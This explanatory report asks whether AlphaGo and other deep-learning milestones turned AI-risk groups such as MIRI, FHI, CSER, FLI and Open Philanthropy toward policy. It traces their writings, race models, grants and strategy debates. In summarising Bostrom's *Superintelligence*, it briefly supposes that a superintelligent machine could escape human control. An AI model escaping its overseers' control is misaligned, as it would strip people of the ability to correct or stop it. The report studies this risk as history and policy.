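# Did AlphaGo and other public deep-learning milestones turn AI-risk groups toward policy?

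## The milestones, the groups and the two explanations

In the 2010s a few small organisations in Britain and the United States worked on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, including human extinction. The best known of these AI-risk groups were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Open Philanthropy, a funder. Much of their early work was philosophy, forecasting and mathematics. By 2017 several of them were also paying for research, staff and outreach aimed at governments, companies and institutions, a change this report calls the policy turn.

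In the same years, deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, produced a series of striking results. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The milestone explanation is that visible results, especially AlphaGo's, caused the groups to turn toward policy. The earlier-priorities explanation is that the groups had already decided to work on policy, and the results mainly brought them an audience.

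### Deep learning and its public successes

Deep learning trains artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each connection's strength slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times with more examples. "Deep" refers to the number of layers between input and output. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) attribute much of the success to depth, because each layer can recombine features from the layer below into more abstract ones. The three won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this work. They acknowledge that the network behind the 2012 breakthrough was basically of a kind LeCun had been developing for years. The big changes were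 a million labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train a network on them.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward signal that reflects how well it did, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Nobody gives it the right answer, and it can start out knowing neither how its surroundings work nor where the rewards lie. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began to develop this idea into a general mathematical framework in the early 1980s, according to ACM (2025), the computing society that gave them the Turing Award. The big practical advances came decades later, after researchers combined the method with deep learning. This combination was bound to interest the AI-risk groups, because much of their theory concerned machines that pursue a goal by means their makers did not choose. A program that finds its own way to a reward is closer to such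 a machine than a program that labels photographs.

A milestone, for present purposes, is a deep-learning result from 2012 to 2017 that people outside the research field widely noticed. The main ones are these:

- 2012: A University of Toronto team won the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the error rate of the winning network, AlexNet, as 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.
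- December 2013: DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari video games from the raw pixels on the screen. It set new records on six of the seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), with the same settings for every game.
- October 2015: AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. DeepMind made the match public on 27 January 2016.
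- March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul.
- May 2017: AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen.
- October 2017: DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by a hundred games to none.

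In the ImageNet contest, a program could offer five labels for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if the right label was missing from all five. The best entry scored an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody submitted a deep-learning model in either year, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. In 2015 it reached about 3.6%, with the very deep networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) describe in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Computer-vision researchers changed their methods almost at once. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in the 2013 contest, more than in the previous three years together, and the vast majority of entries used deep networks. Anyone following the field closely therefore had reason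 to revise their expectations by 2013, well before most newspaper readers had heard of DeepMind.

The Atari result came one year after AlexNet. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, treats the result as a major step because the program went straight from pixels to joystick moves without hand-made features. But some Atari games stayed hard for years, and a system that did well on 57 of them arrived only in 2020.

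*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) begins with two reasons Go had been hard for computers. The number of possible continuations is enormous, and it is difficult to judge from a position who is winning. AlphaGo had a neural network for each problem. The "policy network" picked out promising moves, so the program had fewer lines to search, and the "value network" estimated the winner from the board position, so the program did not have to play every line to the end. According to Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, the team showed the program many amateur games, then had it play thousands more against itself, making the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely.

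DeepMind waited three months to announce Fan Hui's defeat. The AFP report *Game over?* (2016), published on the day of the announcement, reported both the defeat and the plan for a match against Lee Sedol, so the public learned of them at the same time. A decision that an AI-risk group took in December 2015 therefore cannot be a response to AlphaGo unless someone at DeepMind had disclosed the result early. That is possible, since DeepMind and the AI-risk groups had close ties. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at an FHI conference in January 2011, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers.

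### The groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI, the oldest of the groups, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a self-improving AI quickly, then concluded that it would be dangerous unless its builders gave it the right goals. The early idea was that a small, very able group might solve that problem and build the safe AI itself, with little role for governments.

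FHI opened at Oxford University in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to study what Sandberg calls "big-picture questions for human civilization". In its first years it worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement and on catastrophic risks in general. AI became a primary research topic only from 2011. The institute closed in April 2024, after years of conflict with the university's philosophy faculty.

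CSER began at Cambridge University in 2012. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, set it up to study technologies, including AI, that might endanger humanity. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had worked in FHI's administration.

Tallinn also co-founded FLI in the Boston area in 2014, with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. They wanted to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. FLI soon became the convener among the groups. Its conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017 brought its allies together with leading AI researchers.

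Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, which the charity evaluator GiveWell started in 2011 to look for good causes beyond charities with a proven record. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025. AI was one of many causes it was considering until co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which made the announcement, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

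Only FLI clearly began after the 2012 ImageNet result, and all five groups existed before the public had heard of AlphaGo. They shared founders, staff, conferences and, soon, money. If several of them moved toward policy in the same year, that is weaker evidence of a common outside cause than the same shift among five unconnected groups would be.

### What "turning to policy" can mean

A group can write about policy, for example in papers on arms races between AI developers or on which international agreements might work. It can pay people to work on policy, through salaries or grants. It can also deal with governments by advising officials, giving evidence or lobbying. These activities require very different amounts of money and cooperation from others. A philosopher can write a paper on treaties in a few months without anyone's permission, but a research team needs a funder, and a group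 can only meet a minister who is interested.

The groups called much of the writing strategy research, meaning work on how various actors will behave around advanced AI and what should be done, as opposed to technical research on making AI safe. The later and broader term, AI governance, covers the rules, institutions and norms that shape how AI is built and used, as well as the study of them. Following a 2017 blog post by Flynn, *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) distinguishes strategy from "policy implementation", the practical work in government, lobbying and funding. Perry and Uuk complain that the field had produced many proposals but very little on how a proposal becomes law. On that evidence, the groups' writing was still far ahead of their practical grasp of government three years after the match in Seoul.

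The activities also don't come in a fixed order. By Sandberg's account, Bostrom spoke at the United Nations on international security and the emergence of AI on 7 October 2015, the same month as AlphaGo's unannounced match against Fan Hui. FHI launched its Governance of AI Program, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in 2017. FHI's policy turn therefore came before AlphaGo became public if speeches to diplomats count, but after it if only dedicated teams do.

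### What each explanation predicts

In the milestone explanation, results like AlphaGo turned groups toward policy by changing their beliefs about AI. Suppose a researcher expects human-level AI in a century and then watches AlphaGo win. The researcher's timelines, the estimates of when AI of some very high capability will arrive, get shorter, and institutions that take decades to build begin to seem urgent. The researcher may also change their mind about who will build the technology. AlphaGo came from a Google subsidiary and ran on hardware that a small charity couldn't afford. If powerful AI will be developed this way, a small group trying to benefit humanity seems unlikely to build it first, and trying to influence the companies and governments that will build it seems more promising.

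The earlier-priorities explanation rests on two arguments that don't depend on any deep-learning milestone. Competing developers each have a motive to skimp on safety, and a technical solution does no good if the people building AI won't use it. Both arguments were available in 2005. On this view, the groups had worked them out by then, or at least before 2016, but lacked money and anyone in power who would listen.

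| | Milestone explanation | Earlier-priorities explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Policy work is scarce before the milestones and jumps soon after them | Policy writing predates the milestones, and plans to hire predate January 2016 |
| Stated reasons | Decision-makers cite new results and shorter timelines | Decision-makers cite older arguments, and credit the milestones at most with making others listen |
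| Differences between groups | Groups with different founding aims move at about the same time | Groups move, or stay put, in line with what they already thought of policy |

Dates can easily mislead here. Karnofsky's post appeared on 6 May 2016, seven weeks after the last game in Seoul, but the inquiry behind it began before AlphaGo was public. Karnofsky mentions having spent a fair amount of time over the previous year investigating when transformative AI might arrive. Deep learning was already advancing by then, and Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years drew on long discussions with technical advisers about recent progress. A document from 2014 or 2015 therefore counts against AlphaGo as the cause, but ImageNet and Atari remain possible causes. Only the views the groups held before the autumn of 2012 could not have been influenced by any of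 the milestones.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a rival cause in the middle of the period. It argues that a machine far cleverer than people could escape their control, and it became a bestseller. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. The book began in 2009 as a chapter of another book, and an early manuscript circulated at a conference in January 2011, so AlexNet did not prompt it. But deep learning may have helped its sales, since readers in 2014 could see that AI was improving. Any change in the groups during 2015 could come from the book, from deep learning or from both.

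Stated reasons are also hard to interpret. Sandberg writes that questions of governance "became more pressing" in the 2010s with deep learning under way, which is the milestone explanation in brief. Elsewhere in the same history, Sandberg writes that solving AI safety technically might not be enough, because safe development and deployment posed an entirely separate set of problems. That argument doesn't depend on AlphaGo or any other milestone. One person can sincerely give both reasons, and looking back from 2024 it must be hard to tell which one led to the turn toward policy.

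Some differences between the groups have causes unrelated to AI. The Oxford school that first funded FHI pressed its institutes to show how their research could change the world, and was happy to support policy outreach when they could. MIRI had no such funder and, in its early years, no plan that called for one. If FHI turned to policy sooner than MIRI, that would fit the earlier-priorities explanation, but those priorities might have been partly the funder's.

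### Policy windows and focusing events

A group that had long wanted to do policy work, but hired for it only when AlphaGo led officials to start returning its calls, would not fit neatly in either column of the table. Political scientists have studied cases like this for decades, focusing mostly on governments.

The standard account comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in and around the US federal government. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that compete for attention; proposals that specialists develop and exchange, often for years; and politics, which includes elections, the national mood and changes of staff. Occasionally a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a willing government coincide, and action is possible for a short time. Kingdon called this a policy window. Policy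 entrepreneurs, advocates who have already put time and money into a proposal, use the window to present it as the answer to whatever has just come up.

Thomas Birkland studied the sudden events that can open a window. *After Disaster* (1997), his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a good example. The US Congress had debated oil-spill liability since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. Much of the act came from bills that had been stalled for years before the spill.

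Perry and Uuk apply this scheme to AI risk. Their example of a focusing event is AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol, which they class among "Sputnik moments", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The match was sudden, and people heard of it at the same time, but it fits the harm criterion poorly because nobody was hurt and viewers needed some theory to see a board game as a warning. Perry and Uuk also write that an issue needs a focusing event before the public will discuss it. This goes further than Kingdon, who allowed that slower developments, such as a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme, can also draw attention to a problem. A falling ImageNet error rate might be one such development.

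People can also interpret the same event in different ways. Perry and Uuk cite an example from the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, that more information can show how AIDS spreads but cannot settle whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. Similarly, an official could see AlphaGo's win as a lost lead in industry, a threat to jobs, a coming weapon or an early sign of machines that people cannot control. The Sputnik comparison favours the idea of a race, which is close to the opposite of what the AI-risk groups wanted, and Perry and Uuk warn against framings that feed arms races. For an official to conclude that AI posed a catastrophic risk, somebody had to make that case, preferably with a proposal ready.

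Both explanations can therefore be partly true. In Kingdon's account, an event changes policy only where someone already has a proposal, and a proposal can go unused indefinitely until a suitable event occurs. The groups' earlier priorities would then explain what they asked for, and the milestones would explain when anyone took notice and perhaps when hiring for policy work became worth the money. Kingdon's theory is about governments, so it applies to the groups' own decisions only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair because a research institute also has ideas it cannot yet fund and limited opportunities to fund them.

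A compromise like this risks fitting any evidence. It would fail if the groups had no ideas about policy before 2012, because the milestones would then have supplied their priorities as well as their audience. It would also fail if the groups already had the staff, the money and the attention of officials by the end of 2015, because there would then be no change left for AlphaGo to explain.

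## What AI-risk groups had written about policy before AlphaGo

The AI-risk groups had ideas about policy well before the ImageNet result of 2012. One researcher, who later worked on strategy for MIRI, wrote about arms control for AI in 2009. By the end of 2014 the groups had also produced a mathematical model of a race between developers, a survey of proposals that covered regulation, a study of how governments had handled earlier dangers, and a bestselling book. But only a few people did this work, and MIRI deliberately moved away from it in 2013, the year after that result.

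### Arms control for AI, 2009 to 2011

The early papers concern an "intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI programs become as good as people at AI research and design better successors, which design better ones still, until progress is too fast for people to follow. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman joined a dispute over whether regulation could slow this down. Several authors had already called for regulation, to allow time to make the machines safe. Opponents replied that it would fail because countries compete, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman added an account of how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

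Two years later Shulman, by then at MIRI, developed the comparison with Stuart Armstrong, who joined FHI the same year. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an intelligence explosion was a greater danger than drones and other military uses of AI, since a country slightly behind in drones could still deter an attack with older weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so rivals were often years behind. If AI made research many times faster, a lead of a few months could amount to many generations of technology, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely. States that expected this would have a strong reason to hurry.

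They would also risk an accident by hurrying. Shulman and Armstrong recalled that Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it almost certainly wouldn't. There is therefore little historical evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a substantial risk of global catastrophe. An AI accident would threaten everyone, while the winner would get most of the benefit of being first, and the least cautious competitors would tend to take the lead.

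Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from treaties controlling AI than from treaties controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large equipment that inspectors can look for, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Checking compliance would require very intrusive monitoring of those people and computers. Punishment might also come too late, because a country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion could withstand any sanctions. They thought early AI systems might eventually make these problems easier to solve.

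This is an argument about policy, and it appeared in April 2011, about eighteen months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, so no deep-learning milestone can have prompted it. But Shulman and Armstrong were thinking about governments and a new Manhattan Project. A commenter on the online version asked whether a corporate arms race should be considered too, and mentioned IBM. In 2016 the AI in the headlines came from a company, so the milestones could still have changed the groups' ideas about whom they needed to influence.

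### FHI's move into AI

FHI shifted from human enhancement to AI at about the same time. Sandberg recalls that by 2010, enhancement was beginning to look less important over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. He dates the start of the shift to the Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011, FHI's first conference explicitly about AI.

Hassabis spoke at this conference, so FHI's researchers knew of the newly founded DeepMind five years before it announced AlphaGo's first victory over a professional. AlphaGo is therefore less likely to have introduced them to the idea that a serious, well-run company was trying to build general AI.

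The conference is better evidence of interest in AI in general than of interest in policy. Sandberg describes the two people FHI hired for the subject in 2011 and 2012, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, as technical AI safety researchers. The pivot shows that FHI didn't need a deep-learning breakthrough to take AI seriously, but it doesn't show whether FHI would have hired people to study governments without one.

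### The race model

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong promised a game-theoretic model of an AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented one in *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page FHI report dated October 2013. The report formalizes the worry that competition makes developers careless, and remains one of the clearest early explanations of why a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough.

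In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Only the winner's safety level affects whether the AI is safe. If that level is 0.7, the AI works with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%.

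A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when *e* is 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In an example with two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, neither team knows either team's capability, and both begin with complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss to a safe rival is worth 0, so the team gains about 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes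 the cut, and its rival does the same.

As both teams keep cutting safety, a win becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. When safety has fallen to 0.5, a team gains 0.005 and loses 0.005 from another one-point cut, so both teams stop. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams wanted to avoid one. With *n* teams, safety settles at µ / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1.

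If the enmity is halved, each team minds its rival's success only half as much. The first one-point cut then gains a team 0.005, which is no more than it loses. Neither team has a reason to start cutting, so the risk is zero.

More information makes things worse. Suppose the two bitter rivals have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5.

- If neither knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%.
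- If each knows only its own capability, the formula sets safety at half of it, or 0.4 and 0.25. The stronger team wins again, with a 60% chance of disaster.
- If both know both capabilities, the stronger team can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which is the gap between them. If it took more care, the weaker team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions far enough to overtake. The chance of disaster is 70%.

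Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, again with a maximum of 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

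Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capability never discovers that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Knowing only its own capability can be better or worse than knowing every team's, depending on the enmity between teams and how much capability matters.

Extra teams usually add risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are competing.

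The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10 but nearly always does if they range up to 0.1. For two teams at full enmity, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the three risks from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 33% and 42%. As µ shrinks and skill becomes irrelevant, the teams end up taking no precautions.

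Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They think the model may help in "planning and regulating the development of AIs". They also note that secrecy about capabilities can lower the risk in the model but make trust harder to build. Their recommendations don't specify which governments or companies should carry them out.

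The model is also very simple, as its makers admit. In it, every team feels the same enmity toward every other and knows exactly how much safety it is giving up. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a team that thinks the risk is negligible will cut precautions even without a competitor. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

The model's assumptions matter more than its numbers for explaining what caused the policy turn. It assumes that the first powerful AI will be a great prize, that it might cause a disaster and that precautions take time. None of these assumptions depends on neural networks, Go or any other particular result. The report is dated a year after AlexNet, so its date alone doesn't rule out AlexNet's influence. But Shulman and Armstrong had listed most of the model's elements in April 2011, before any of the milestones: the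 number of competitors, the trade-off between risk and speed, how strongly each side wants to be first, and luck in how long development takes.

### Proposals and precedents

In 2013 MIRI published a broader review of the options, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals they found into action by society, outside constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AI safe from within. The proposals for action by society included review boards for AI research, international surveillance and giving up the technology altogether. There was evidently enough writing on these subjects by 2013 to be worth surveying, but surveying proposals isn't a commitment to any of them, and most of the options had nothing to do with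 government.

In September 2013 MIRI wrote about governments directly in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, for which it asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policymakers had dealt with earlier dangers that resembled AI. They judged the resemblance by six features. The timing of the threat from AGI may be hard to predict, and the world may have little experience of it. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination and much careful work in advance. Policymakers would have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

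The cases gave a patchy picture:

- Climate change turned out to be a poor match. Its worst harms fall mainly on poor people far from power, and MIRI thought the expected damage much smaller than the damage from AI.
- The 2008 financial crisis was a better one. It hurt many powerful people, yet regulators, banks and others failed to recognise and prevent it. Sinick saw overconfidence, neglect of unlikely disasters and a tendency to assume that the problem was someone else's job.
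- Severe magnetic storms from the sun, which can damage satellites and power grids, seemed too small. Even the highest estimate Sinick found, $30 billion a year, came to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, against about $13 trillion in losses to Americans from the 2008 crisis.
- The eradication of smallpox was a triumph of global coordination, but the disease had been around for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it at home.
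- Sinick looked only briefly at cyberwarfare, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the Cuban missile crisis, and MIRI thought these needed more study before it could offer even initial thoughts.

MIRI acknowledged that the work was shallow. Sinick's view of the financial crisis relied on one book, by the former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder, and the summary of the ozone case relied on the first hundred pages of another book. MIRI published early to get feedback, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions. Its most definite finding was that the 2008 crisis gave "some small reason to be concerned" that policymakers would not manage AGI wisely.

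The study shows that MIRI was thinking about governments, but it contained no plan for influencing them. Its purpose was to help decide how much effort AI risk deserved compared with other problems. A conclusion that officials were likely to fail could support either trying to help them or trying to solve the problem without them.

Policy was also a small part of MIRI's output that year. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists 51 public papers, chapters, articles and interviews in its strategic and expository work. Judging by their titles, no more than a handful concern what governments or competing developers might do. Many of the others deal with forecasting, the speed of progress in algorithms, or the philosophy of very large stakes. "Strategic research" thus covered much more than policy, and its existence alone is weak evidence of interest in government. In the same review, Luke Muehlhauser,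 MIRI's executive director, gave AI researchers and "mega-philanthropists", but not officials, as examples of people the institute wanted to influence.

### Coordination and government in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much larger audience. Most of the book is about what a superintelligent machine might do and how its makers might control it. In a late chapter on strategy, Bostrom returns to the race model and warns that competing projects may sacrifice safety for speed. He argues for collaboration, which would reduce the pressure to hurry and spread the benefits more widely. He also proposes a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In an earlier chapter, he considers whether governments would notice a leading project, monitor it or take it over.

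This was a case for coordination more than a programme for officials. The publication date also doesn't show when the argument was developed. In October 2013 Muehlhauser was starting a reading group for a nearly complete draft, which he described as "all about the strategic picture", and MIRI reported that it had spent more than 100 hours giving feedback on drafts. Most of the book's strategic thinking must therefore date from before DeepMind published its Atari results in December 2013.

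ImageNet's influence is harder to rule out, because the published book doesn't show which passages on coordination were already in the January 2011 manuscript. Shulman and Armstrong's work from the same year shows only that people close to Bostrom were making the central argument by then.

### MIRI's move away from strategy

MIRI did less of this research as deep learning advanced, which suggests that the groups had not all been waiting for a chance to work on policy. After several months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would cut back on public outreach and put most of its research effort into the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI with humane values. Strategic research would take a minority of the research budget, although Shulman would spend nearly the whole year on it.

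MIRI gave three reasons in the announcement. Good strategic research was hard to buy, because few people knew enough to do it and much of the existing thinking had never been written up clearly. MIRI had an advantage in Friendly AI, chiefly because of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Mathematics also attracted academics more easily. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI also left outreach to FHI and CSER, partly because Oxford and Cambridge had a prestige it couldn't match.

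Muehlhauser gave a fuller explanation on 27 October 2013, in a long discussion of MIRI's strategy. According to MIRI's published summary of the disagreements (MIRI, 2014), the other participants were Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and the biophysicist Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt were often puzzled by what MIRI was doing.

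In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser says he changed his mind in favour of technical research at the beginning of 2013. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress and nobody else would. He expected that only people trying to build a safe AI would be able to answer some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build than an unsafe one. He also says that technical problems attracted exceptionally able people, who might then think about strategy too, and that they got more attention from universities. He adds that FHI and other organisations had taken over much of the strategy work and community-building that had occupied MIRI for most of its history.

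Two of these reasons are about recruiting and reputation, and one assumes that other groups will continue the strategic work. None is that policy doesn't matter. Familiarity with a policy problem was clearly not enough to turn a group toward policy, since this group knew the argument about races, employed one of its originators, and still decided that its next dollar should go to mathematics.

Deep learning came up in the same conversation as a design question. Amodei imagined that Google might build a general vision system within 10 or 20 years, using statistical methods that nobody fully understood, and asked whether it could be a safe component of a larger AI. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about such a component at current levels of power, but much more worried about systems that modify themselves. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine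 learning", and wanted a different architecture that was safe from the ground up. He saw progress in machine learning as a reason to do more technical work.

The participants also disagreed about governments. Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for officials to understand: asteroids, global warming, an engineered virus, nanotechnology and AI. He thought their understanding would end somewhere between the virus and nanotechnology. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, saying that once a technology had national security implications, it was "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up". Amodei pointed out that NASA took the risk from asteroids seriously. Karnofsky also wanted to look at how people had handled dangerous technologies in the past. MIRI had begun similar work with Sinick a month earlier.

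This disagreement is useful evidence because it predates AlphaGo and the people involved later made different choices. Karnofsky's organisation made AI risk a major priority in 2016. MIRI announced a pivot toward policy and outreach in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, eight years after the match in Seoul. If AlphaGo had been enough to turn a group toward policy, MIRI should have moved much sooner. The difference fits better with the explanation that groups' earlier priorities shaped their choices, since MIRI had doubted that governments could understand AI.

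Karnofsky's favoured plan in 2013 was to persuade AI researchers that the danger was real, and officials were a secondary concern. MIRI's choice to focus on Friendly AI research depended partly on what it believed other groups were doing. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI described the new focus as tested and validated, and set out to recruit more Friendly AI researchers. It noted that FHI, CSER and FLI were having success with outreach, but that AI researchers were responding by asking what technical problems they could work on.

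### What dated texts can establish

The idea that AI might need treaties, regulation or cooperation between rivals already appeared in texts from 2009 and 2011, so AI-risk groups did not get it from ImageNet or AlphaGo. This rules out one version of the milestone explanation.

The texts are much weaker evidence of how many people held these views or how strongly. Shulman wrote or co-wrote the 2009 paper, the 2011 paper and the race model, so three of the most important early documents partly reflect one person's interests. Publication dates can also mislead. The race model did not appear in a journal until 2016, so someone who searched only academic journals might mistake it for a response to AlphaGo.

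A paper also can't show that anyone would have acted on it. The groups could have kept publishing papers about AI races and treaties for another decade without hiring a policy team or building relationships with officials.

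## When money and staff were committed to policy work

The first large grants for AI policy work came in 2015, before the public had heard of AlphaGo. Grants and job offers are better evidence of a group's priorities than papers are, because the same money could have gone to something else. These are the main commitments, with AlphaGo's matches for comparison:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | FLI holds its Puerto Rico conference, publishes an open letter and asks for proposals, including proposals for AI policy centres |
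| July 2015 | FLI recommends $1.5 million for an Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy |
| December 2015 | The Leverhulme Trust gives £10 million for a new AI centre led by Cambridge |
| *27 January 2016* | *DeepMind announces AlphaGo's defeat of Fan Hui* |
| *March 2016* | *AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol* |
| April 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority for the year |
| February 2017 | FHI and CSER hold a workshop on malicious uses of AI |
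| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives FHI about $2 million |
| *May 2017* | *AlphaGo beats Ke Jie* |
| Late 2017 | FHI launches its Governance of AI Program |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy recommends up to £13.4 million for FHI over three years |

### The open letter and the call for proposals

In January 2015 FLI invited leading AI researchers and experts in law, economics and catastrophic risk to a private conference in Puerto Rico. On 11 January, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced an open letter that followed the conference. Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and DeepMind's three founders signed it, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" but did not ask for regulation.

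Elon Musk, who also signed, then pledged $10 million for such research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk acted after seeing how many AI researchers agreed.

Deep learning was part of the background to all this, though the letter doesn't name it or mention AlexNet or the Atari program. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question-answering, and credits them to shared theory, more data and more processing power. Still, image classification had improved mainly because of deep learning, and the signatories said progress in AI made safety research timely.

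CSER's director was more explicit a few weeks later. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) attributed the timing of the conference and letter to new methods, with deep learning listed first, that had rapidly improved image and speech recognition, robotics and self-driving cars. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that effects on society that had seemed far away "now suddenly seem pressing". This is good evidence for a version of the milestone explanation in which ImageNet and the progress that followed it matter more than AlphaGo. But Ó hÉigeartaigh was explaining why so many people had come together over AI in general. The effects were mostly near-term, such as unemployment and accidents involving self-driving cars, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought human-level AI was at least decades away.

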